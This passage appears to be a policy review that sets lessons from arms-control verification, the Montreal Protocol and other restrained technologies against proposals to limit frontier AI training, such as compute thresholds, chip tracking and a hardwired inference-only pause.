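In a simplified version of their model, a deal that relies on inspections needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that it endangers the inspected country. If spies and satellites already provide enough openness to deter cheating, the countries can do without inspectors. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no agreement will satisfy both sides. The model implies that without this conflict between openness and safety, rivals could always reach a deal by adding inspections, however tempting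 cheating was.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 needed no inspectors because they limited battleships and other large warships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. Governments also discussed limits on armies and air forces, but a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers, so only close inspection would have shown whether a country was complying. Britain refused to allow such inspections. Its ministers worried that inspectors would discover how few military supplies the country had, and that France would then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

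Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that inspections would expose how he was protected and help his enemies overthrow him. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded him, and inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived. His fear was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and the United States was supporting his opponents. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had weapons.

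Coe and Vaynman argue that without this problem Iraq would have accepted inspections and avoided the 2003 war. This claim is less certain than their account of why Saddam resisted, because the United States wanted him gone for other reasons too and might not have accepted even a clean report. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues more generally that verification becomes relevant only once both sides are open to a deal.

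Better inspection methods can sometimes make it possible to check a ban without exposing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials then realised that they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one missile plant, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

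Politics had also changed after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. Vaynman later argued in a book that a new leader or domestic unrest can make an agreement possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*. The sensor was probably necessary for the missile treaty, but it would have achieved little if Soviet leaders had not wanted a treaty.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, which makes these cases important. But the fear of inspectors did not cause all of that spending, because some of the rivals would have armed anyway.

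### How much detection a deal needs

Monitoring does not have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose a country gains G if it cheats without detection, loses L if its rival detects the cheating in time to respond, and gets zero if it complies. If p is the chance of timely detection, the average result of cheating is

(1 − p)G − pL.

Cheating does not pay when this is below zero, which means that

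p > G/(G + L).

If a country would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, the chance of detection has to exceed 50% to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance has to exceed 90%. A country considering a weapon that would let it defeat its rival outright faces the second situation, because no ordinary penalty would compare with winning.

A limited agreement can therefore be easier to keep than a total ban. In Coe and Vaynman's example, a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero because one hidden bomb would change the balance less. But a total ban has a practical advantage, since an inspector who finds one bomb has found a violation and does not have to count the rest.

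The time it takes to build the weapon also matters. Suppose monitors have a 20% chance of noticing a secret programme each year, independently of other years. Their chance of noticing it within four years is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. If G equals L, that is enough to deter a country that needs four years to build a battleship, but the 20% chance in a single year is not enough to deter one that can convert its airliners within that time.

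Detection deters cheating only if somebody acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, complains that the US government is usually reluctant to respond when it catches an opponent cheating, because it wants to protect the agreement. If governments punished only half the violations they detected, and a country that escaped punishment kept its gain, then with G equal to L, cheating would break even on average even if every violation were detected. Iraq was in roughly this position in the 1980s, when other governments did little about its use of gas.

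A country that suspects its rival of cheating also has more reason to cheat, because complying alone would leave it worse off. If it expects to gain G by cheating undetected, lose L if caught, and lose C by complying, the chance of detection has to exceed (G + C)/(G + L) to deter it. When G equals L and C is half as large, suspicion raises the threshold from 50% to 75%. Soviet officials who thought the Americans had kept their biological weapons would have needed much stronger reasons to give up their own.

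Nobody can measure G, L or C very well, so negotiators cannot use the formula to work out how many inspections to ask for. It does help explain why the same inspections might work for one weapon and not for another.

### Twenty-four weapon technologies

Coe and Vaynman chose which cases to study. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe tried to avoid this in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) by studying every type of weapon that states had used in the modern era. They compared several existing lists of military technologies and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies, from machine guns to cyber weapons.

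The researchers scored each technology on two qualities, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. The researchers asked whether the two versions looked different, whether manufacturers developed them differently, whether owners used them in different ways or places, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When a technology is widely used, inspectors have more chances to see something else that matters. The researchers judged integration by the range of uses and the cost of each additional unit.

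They then weighed the answers and scored each quality high or low. Air defence, for example, scored high on distinguishability because civilian radar stations have no missiles beside them and would take a long time to convert. It also scored high on integration because armies place air defences near almost everything they want to protect.

Five technologies changed enough over time that the researchers counted them twice, which produced 29 cases.

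| Military and civilian versions | Range of uses | Cases | Examples | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Narrow | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, satellites before 1970 | Limits on both |
| Easy to tell apart | Wide | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Some limit in most cases |
| Hard to tell apart | Narrow | 6 | Nuclear technology, poison gas, rockets before 1970 | Limits on three |
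| Hard to tell apart | Wide | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, satellites since 1970 | Only the ban on biological weapons |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". Technologies in this group resemble civilian products, so they need close inspection, but that would expose too much else. The group's only agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no inspectors. Motor vehicles are also in the group, and no agreement limits them. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to belong there too.

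Military nuclear technology is just as hard to distinguish from its civilian version, but inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from the country's nuclear plants. They mentioned no danger to the rest of their defences, and they saw that inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack.

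The study's best evidence comes from anti-satellite weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to limit them in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections would reveal too much. Yet the two governments signed a treaty limiting long-range missiles in 1979 and another banning intermediate-range missiles in 1987, so hostility between them does not easily explain why they failed to agree on satellites.

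A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, but the superpowers limited these missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but analysts could not tell the space programme from the military one because both used the same rockets and launch sites. Later the Soviet Union put its military missiles in underground silos and built larger rockets for space. Better satellites and more distinctive missiles arrived at about the same time, so we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

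A study like this can show whether a pattern holds across a set of weapons, and the negotiators' own papers can show whether they had the worries the theory predicts. Such a study can't measure the size of the effect. The researchers who proposed the theory also designed the scores and chose the dates at which a technology moved from one group to another, and they knew which negotiations had succeeded.

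The numbers support the theory's claim about telling military and civilian versions apart better than its claim about integration, meaning how wide a technology's range of uses is. States agreed on limits in most of the 18 cases where the two versions were easy to tell apart, but in only four of the 11 where they were not. Among those 11, states agreed in three of the six cases with a narrower range of uses and in one of the five with a wide range. If the four agreements were distributed at random among the 11 cases, the group of five would contain one or none about 35% of the time. The argument that integration makes agreement harder therefore depends mostly on the history of the anti-satellite talks.

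Counting agreements is also an imperfect way to measure restraint. The study lists machine guns among the weapons that states have limited, but armies everywhere use them. It counts only formal agreements, so it would miss a weapon that governments avoided without signing anything.

The researchers did take one precaution against inflating the support for their theory. They left out technologies that are not weapons by themselves, such as semiconductors and satellite navigation. Most of these would have belonged to the dead zone, and no treaty limits them, so they would have counted as support for the theory even though governments had little reason to want such a treaty.

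### A chemical withdrawn from use

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were already in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam around the world when two chemists warned in 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments ended nearly all production in those countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

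Substitutes made it much easier to phase out CFCs. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had resisted limits for years, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell their replacements. Customers could still buy refrigerators, though some paid more. Richer countries also paid into a fund to help poorer ones switch.

The protocol barred members from buying CFCs from countries that had not joined, and later from selling CFCs to them, so a country that stayed out to profit from everyone else's restraint would have lost much of its market. CFCs also harmed the people who made and used them, since more ultraviolet light meant more skin cancer at home as well as abroad.

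Monitors later caught a serious violation. In 2018 American government scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, used mainly to make foam, had been rising since about 2012, although production was supposed to have ended. The following year an international team compared air samples from South Korea and Japan with models of the wind and traced 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei. Investigators from an environmental group had already found Chinese foam manufacturers using CFC-11 because it was cheap. The Chinese authorities tightened enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

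The scientists did not need permission to enter a Chinese factory, so the conflict between openness and safety never arose. But several years passed before anyone reported the violation. That was soon enough to protect the ozone layer, which recovers over decades, but would have been far too late if the factories had been making a weapon that could decide a war in six months.

### Useful technologies that rules held back

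Restraint can also stop people from using a technology that would have helped them. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because of ethical objections or harm that would fall mostly on others. It has studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials.

Many countries have blocked nuclear power stations or made them very expensive. Italy abandoned nuclear power after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl accident, and Germany decided to close its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. AI Impacts estimates that safety regulation raised the cost of building a plant in the United States tenfold. In one summary, it estimates that some countries lost $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year by restricting nuclear power, though elsewhere it mentions tens of billions of dollars.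 Cleaner air would have saved most of those lives if nuclear plants had replaced coal.

Blocking construction also held back the technology itself. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity reduced the cost of new plants by a roughly constant fraction. From about 1970, companies built fewer plants and tried fewer designs because of opposition and regulation, so they learned less about how to build plants cheaply. Nuclear power then became less attractive even to people who did not fear it. But France kept building reactors, so these decisions did not amount to worldwide restraint.

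In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then expose them to the disease. The usual method is to vaccinate thousands of people and wait for some to catch it. According to AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials*, a challenge trial can take two months instead of many months or years. But the first one for a Covid-19 vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested the usual way.

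The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* describes an estimate that challenge trials would have brought vaccine approval forward by one to eight months. The estimate assumes that each month gained would have saved 720,000 years of life, for a total of between 720,000 and 5.76 million. The real benefit would also have depended on how fast factories could make the vaccine.

Past trials seem to have posed little danger to volunteers. A review described in Reason's *It's OK To Let People Take Risks for Medical Science* found that 0.2% of them had serious medical problems and none died. Those trials mostly involved diseases that doctors understood and could treat, which was not true of Covid-19 in early 2020. Ethics committees had to approve any trial, and AI Impacts thinks that fear of blame made them cautious, as it does other regulators.

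As with geoengineering, AI Impacts doubts these examples because it is unclear who could have captured the value. Cleaner air would have benefited the public much more than the company that owned the power station. Pfizer and Moderna would not necessarily have earned more by selling vaccines two months earlier. If the companies had little to gain, regulators and public opinion did not have to overcome a strong incentive. The objection applies only partly, because switching from coal could have saved American electricity producers money and governments spend heavily to protect public health.

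### Sandberg's conditions and the choice of cases

Sandberg drew his conditions from a different set of examples. He thinks bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when its use is obvious, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. Bans tend to fail when people badly want the technology or can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, or when many parties are involved.

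Some of his less familiar examples show how a single point of control can help. A 2006 American law stopped banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, though it did not forbid people to gamble online. Some gamblers got around it, but the law prevented a large online market aimed at Americans from developing. File sharing had no such point of control, and it survived years of lawsuits.

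Low demand predicts restraint well for the cases in the table, such as blinding lasers. The need for visible equipment predicts it less well. The hydrogen bomb required huge factories and a test that the whole world could detect, while heritable editing requires only a small laboratory. If visibility were all that mattered, the hydrogen bomb should have been much easier to stop than heritable editing.

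The Montreal Protocol succeeded even though it involved many governments and companies and CFCs were in wide demand. Sandberg's list leaves out the availability of substitutes, which helped the protocol succeed, and harm to the user, which helped keep gas off some battlefields. Adding both would make his conditions fit the table better, but the table would not be an independent test of the revised list, because its cases suggested the additions.

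The table also favours famous cases and leaves out the forgotten proposals that Maas collected. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching related writing, then chose promising examples. This is a sensible way to find out whether restraint ever happens, but it cannot show how often. A historian looking for arms races would have the opposite bias, favouring cases where restraint failed.

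Its list of cases that nobody at the organisation has yet investigated includes airships, fracking and the use of nuclear explosions in construction, which the United States and the Soviet Union both tried and gave up. It would be a fairer test to pick cases at random from such a list, and judge each technology's prospects before looking at what happened to it, than to add another famous weapon to the table.

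## Proposals to limit AI, measured against the record

Very few organisations can build frontier AI, and they need enormous facilities to do it, as was true of the hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, in a Texan data centre larger than Central Park. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing needed to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase.

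The chips also come from very few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even an advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy this supply chain.

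### Where frontier AI falls

Satellite images can reveal a large data centre but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Negotiators had the same trouble with spacecraft that could either repair a satellite or wreck it. Vaynman and Volpe expected military AI to fall into their "dead zone", where inspectors would have to look so closely that they would see too much else. But according to the online supplement, the best AI chips are so specialised that tracking them would have few side effects. That is a good answer for a warehouse full of chips, but a weaker one for a working data centre, which may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces.

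The expected gain from going ahead with AI is very large, and expected gain was the best predictor of the historical outcomes. Possible harm to the user could offset it. If a developer could lose control of an advanced model, winning the race might be as dangerous as losing it, much as poison gas could blow back on the army that released it. But this risk deters only people who believe in it, and governments and companies disagree widely about it.

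AI is harder to control than almost anything in the historical record because models are easy to copy. Training a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026). The best models that anyone can download take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. When South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs, inspectors could compare its production records with the uranium that remained. A developer that deleted a model would have no similar way to prove that it had kept no copy.

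All this suggests placing controls on training, before there is a model to copy. Two detailed proposals do so.

### An agreement to limit training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a halt led by the United States and China. The institute has long warned that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction.

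The two governments would first find the existing chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. They would track new chips from the factory. Nobody could keep chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored data centre. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to these centres and check that the chips were running existing models, not training new ones.

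The agreement measures a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. It bans runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The upper limit is low enough that the agreement would have banned the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

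The limit on unmonitored chips fits these numbers fairly well. If an H100 does 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach the lower threshold and about four years to reach the upper one.

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or helps people evade the monitoring. Work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only known methods, since a new method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

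Of the proposed limits on AI, a ban on research has the least support from history. Fission researchers censored themselves in 1940, but they kept working, and most of them wanted to beat Germany. A ban on AI research would require thousands of people to give up their field, perhaps for decades. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines software that would scan everything people ask AI models to do, looking for banned research. The software works only on monitored chips. Because running a model takes so few chips, governments would have to monitor virtually all the relevant clusters to have much confidence in the result.

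Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions and, if those failed, action to disrupt their AI projects. The halt would end once researchers had been solving safety problems for several years and agreed that their methods worked. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan forgoes useful AI, hurts industry and financial markets, could leak secrets and gives up the American lead. China would be agreeing to stop while behind, as the Soviet Union would have done under the Baruch Plan.

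### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Three of them, the economist Barry Eichengreen, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, summarised it in a newspaper article published in English in Mint and in Spanish as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*.

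Under one proposal, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI models efficiently and make inference-only chips instead. Some of these would have one approved model built permanently into their circuits. Inference is the calculation that produces an answer from a finished model. Training also requires a computer to repeatedly compare the model's answers with the desired ones and adjust the model's parameters.

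The pause would then proceed in stages. While factories switched to making the new chips, governments would register the existing ones and check that nobody was using them for training. As the new chips became plentiful, owners would retire the old ones. Scientists who needed chips capable of training could use them openly at internationally governed sites.

Chips with a built-in model already exist, but few customers want one that will be out of date within months. A pause on new models would keep such chips useful for years, which would make the pause easier to enforce.

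The design also shares the best idea in the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, that inspectors should not have to guess an owner's intentions. Once the old chips were gone, having a chip capable of training outside the approved sites would itself be a violation, whatever its owner was doing with it.

The years before that would be the difficult ones. Fithian concedes that the tools for checking existing chips are still under development. He relies mainly on the size of the violation, because a cheat would have to divert a huge number of chips for months while pretending to use them for something else. He also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against staking most technical and political effort on proving that chips run only inference. The alternative is to verify that training stays within agreed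 limits, which is probably harder but would let some training continue.

### How fast a fixed limit wears away

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years a training run at a fixed limit can produce a model that once took r^t times as much computation. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of r = 3. At that rate, after five years a run of 10^24 operations could do what used to take 3^5 × 10^24, or 243 × 10^24.

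Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. They probably differ partly because some include better data and later stages of training. The table also includes 10 as a middle value. Its figures are based on the assumption that Astra took about 10^27 operations, roughly what 100,000 current chips could do in five months.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | What a fixed limit admits after five years | Time until a run of 10^24 shrinks below the monitoring threshold | Time until a model like Astra fits under the ban |
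|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 243 times as much | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 100,000 times | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 778 million times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

At the highest rate, the agreement would not last long beyond the negotiations. But nobody has observed any of these rates during a halt. Progress would probably slow, because researchers find many improvements by running large experiments, which both proposals would stop. A single discovery could also make progress jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress at once.

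Scher and colleagues respond with the ban on research. Governments could also lower the limits, but they would then have to monitor smaller clusters and eventually ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if possible. *Is a pause enforceable?*, a post introducing a paper on how to police AI chips, suggests that every such policy has a breakdown point at which training runs become too small to detect.

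Eichengreen and his co-authors claim that their pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, the run that took 100,000 chips would need only two after ten years, which would seriously weaken this claim. If efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year, the run would still need about 900. A cheat who wanted to go well beyond Astra would need more chips, but far fewer than a data centre the size of a park would hold. So the hardwired pause needs either much slower gains in efficiency or the removal of almost all the old chips, and their article does not propose a ban on research to slow those gains.

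Developers can also improve an existing model without training it again. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model trained with less than 10^25 operations can reach frontier performance if it makes many attempts at a problem, reasons at length or uses software tools. This is a problem for a plan that would spread chips designed for inference widely around the world, because approved models could get much better during the pause and help people look for more efficient ways to train.

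*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a related lesson from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. That deal kept Iran about a year away from enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to react. For AI, the post argues, this time to react shrinks as the permitted models improve, because each one helps to build the next. It therefore favours stopping development while models are still well below the dangerous level.

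### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's *The Closing Window* (August 2026) examines what could prevent governments from restraining AI even if they all wanted to. Barnett, one of the four people behind the Scher agreement, uses it as his model of what restraint would require. He sorts the threats into four groups and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Examples | Could governments undo it? |
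|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips spread too widely to find; owners defeat the monitoring | Difficult for lost chips, possible for monitoring |
| Training limits | More efficient algorithms; new methods; training split across small clusters | Almost impossible for knowledge, difficult for split training |
| Dangerous models | A developer builds or releases a model that can cause a catastrophe or help to build one that can | Almost impossible |
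| Politics | Dependence on AI; company lobbying; states refuse inspections | Mixed |

The ratings are one researcher's opinions, but they follow a sensible pattern. A government can reverse its policy on inspections, but it can't make thousands of people forget an algorithm or delete copies of a model it can't find.

Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any that somebody could modify to help develop a catastrophic one. He assumes that existing systems don't meet this definition, so people could keep using them freely. That assumption may already be out of date, because OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September. If an existing model does meet the definition, limiting training is no longer enough, and governments would also have to control inference, which he considers substantially harder.

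He recommends steps that require little sacrifice now: tracking where chips go, requiring new ones to report their location, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated, developing better monitoring, making companies report what their models can do, and talking to China. None of these would halt AI development. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated could still take these steps in case it is wrong, although tracking chips would also give it a new means of surveillance.

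### Monitoring that doubles as spying

Daley objects that monitoring AI would double as spying. The objection applies especially to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, which argues that a slowdown need not wait for privacy-preserving technology. Under its proposal, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading companies and read their internal messages and work logs.

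Such inspectors would probably notice a large secret training run, but they would also learn how the company trains its models, which is what a rival most wants to know. American AI companies also supply the Pentagon's classified networks, so a Chinese inspector might see much more than training. An American president could not assume that inspectors at OpenAI would learn as little about the country's other defences as inspectors in a nuclear plant do.

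Barnett answers that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. But those treaties specified what inspectors could look at, as the 1987 missile treaty had done with its sensor at the factory gate. An equivalent for AI would show that a chip was not training a model, but would not reveal what the chip was doing instead. Governments could also switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they had no power. This would reveal very little, but the owners would lose all the income from running existing models. Governments negotiating a treaty would have to choose between exposing secrets, giving up revenue and waiting for better instruments.

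### Nuclear comparisons and political will

The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons warns that nuclear analogies can mislead people about AI. A bomb needs a scarce material that inspectors can weigh, while AI algorithms and trained models can spread as files. Companies also sell AI to millions of customers, whereas a bomb earns its owner nothing. And governments agreed on what a nuclear explosion was, but they have no agreed test for a dangerous model.

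The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* accepts the comparison with nuclear weapons but draws the opposite conclusion from most people who make it. It notes that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and argues that American protection did far more than the treaty to discourage the rest. South Korea's history supports the claim about American power, but Sweden's does not, and nine nuclear states is far fewer than Kennedy feared. The argument is most convincing when applied to China, because the United States has no leverage there comparable to the troops it could threaten to withdraw from South Korea in 1975.

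*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and that the company could comply only by disabling them for everyone. Anthropic said that rival systems could already reproduce the weakness that had worried officials. The institute concludes that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI instead of trying to stop its development.

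The United States and its allies dominate the chip supply chain, which gives them some leverage that this argument leaves out. But using that leverage against China, as American export controls do, gives China a strong reason to make its own chips. Fithian thinks imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than negotiating one with it.

James Lewis doubts that such proposals are politically realistic, because the major powers show little interest in formal limits. Ferguson (2026), writing in June in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, also saw little sign of an American-Chinese agreement on AI arms control. The two governments have since opened a dialogue but have agreed no limits on training. The people behind both proposals largely concede the point. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not exist yet, but believe it would if people and their leaders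 understood the risks. Holliday calls political will possibly the hardest part, though he thinks attitudes might change rapidly if cyberattacks crippled critical infrastructure. Alarm alone may not be enough. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 arguably helped bring about the partial test ban ten months later, but Hiroshima led only to the Baruch Plan.

Mistrust of motives is another obstacle. After Anthropic's June report raised the idea of slowing or pausing frontier research, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed days earlier for a stock market listing at close to $1 trillion. Critics in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) say that a slowdown would strengthen the leading companies just as others were catching up. Eichengreen and his co-authors admit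 that the pause they propose could create privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

The United States could slow AI somewhat on its own without losing its lead to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and that they would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to copy and would slow down somewhat too. These are estimates of something nobody can observe directly, and they concern moderate restrictions. Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a complete American halt. Even a year would be far short of the decade or more that both proposals call for.

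### The cost of benefits forgone

A long halt could delay medicines, scientific discoveries and cheaper services. The delays to nuclear power and to Covid-19 vaccine trials show that caution can lead to deaths, though usually no one can identify the people who died because of it. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* replies that people could keep using today's models, which they have barely begun to exploit. That would reduce the loss, but people would still miss out on whatever only better models could do. If future models would cure diseases that present ones cannot, every year of delay would harm people with those diseases.

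The length of the halt therefore matters a great deal. Scher and colleagues think five years might not be enough, and want safety researchers to agree that the problem is solved before training resumes. This might work if researchers could learn what they needed from existing models. But if they could learn it only by building more advanced ones, the condition would never be met and the halt would become permanent.

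In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith supports the aim, but thinks the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice, especially between countries. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic. He does not rule out an extraordinary effort, because AI's growing effects could change politics quickly and governments have made efforts on that scale before. Those precedents show that governments can mobilise, but they include the Manhattan Project as well as the test bans, so they offer little evidence of whether a mobilised government would choose to stop.

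### Going slower to keep the option of stopping

Most of these arguments assume a choice between racing and halting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator who can limit how fast a company scales up a technology. Nobody knows whether the technology is good or bad for society. People learn about it by using it and by waiting, but they can't reverse any step they take.

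Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being good. At full scale, it brings society a benefit of 10 a year if it is good and a loss of 30 a year if it is bad. The average is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 a year, which seems to favor going ahead. Now suppose the technology runs for two years and society learns after the first whether it is good. The table shows society's average total for each choice, assuming that half the scale brings half the benefit or loss.

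| Scale in the first year | If waiting reveals the truth | If only use reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 |
| Half | 6 | 6 |
| Full | 4 | 4 |

Starting at half scale earns 1 in the first year. In the second year, society expands a good technology, for an average gain of 8, but cannot undo the half-scale use of a bad one, for an average loss of 3. The total is 6. Going slower beats going at full speed in both columns because society can still stop before the full harm occurs. Stopping completely is best only if society would learn whether the technology is good or bad just by waiting.

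A company that kept all the gains but suffered only a third of the losses might choose differently, because going straight to full scale would bring it 12 on average, more than any other choice.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can guard against this with a cap that changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it ran the technology itself. The company may know more, but it will stay below the cap only when it has reason for caution, and that caution benefits society too. No other policy gives society a better guaranteed minimum, whatever the company privately knows and for any preferences that exaggerate gains or discount harms in this way. Of the policies with that guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator would never later want to replace, provided the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

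In the model, a single regulator can enforce the cap, so it applies more easily to American companies under American law than to the United States and China. The model also assumes that waiting only brings information. In Barnett's account, waiting also does harm, because chips spread and algorithms improve in the meantime. For a speed limit on training to preserve the option to stop, governments would also have to track chips and find some way to slow the research that makes large training runs unnecessary.
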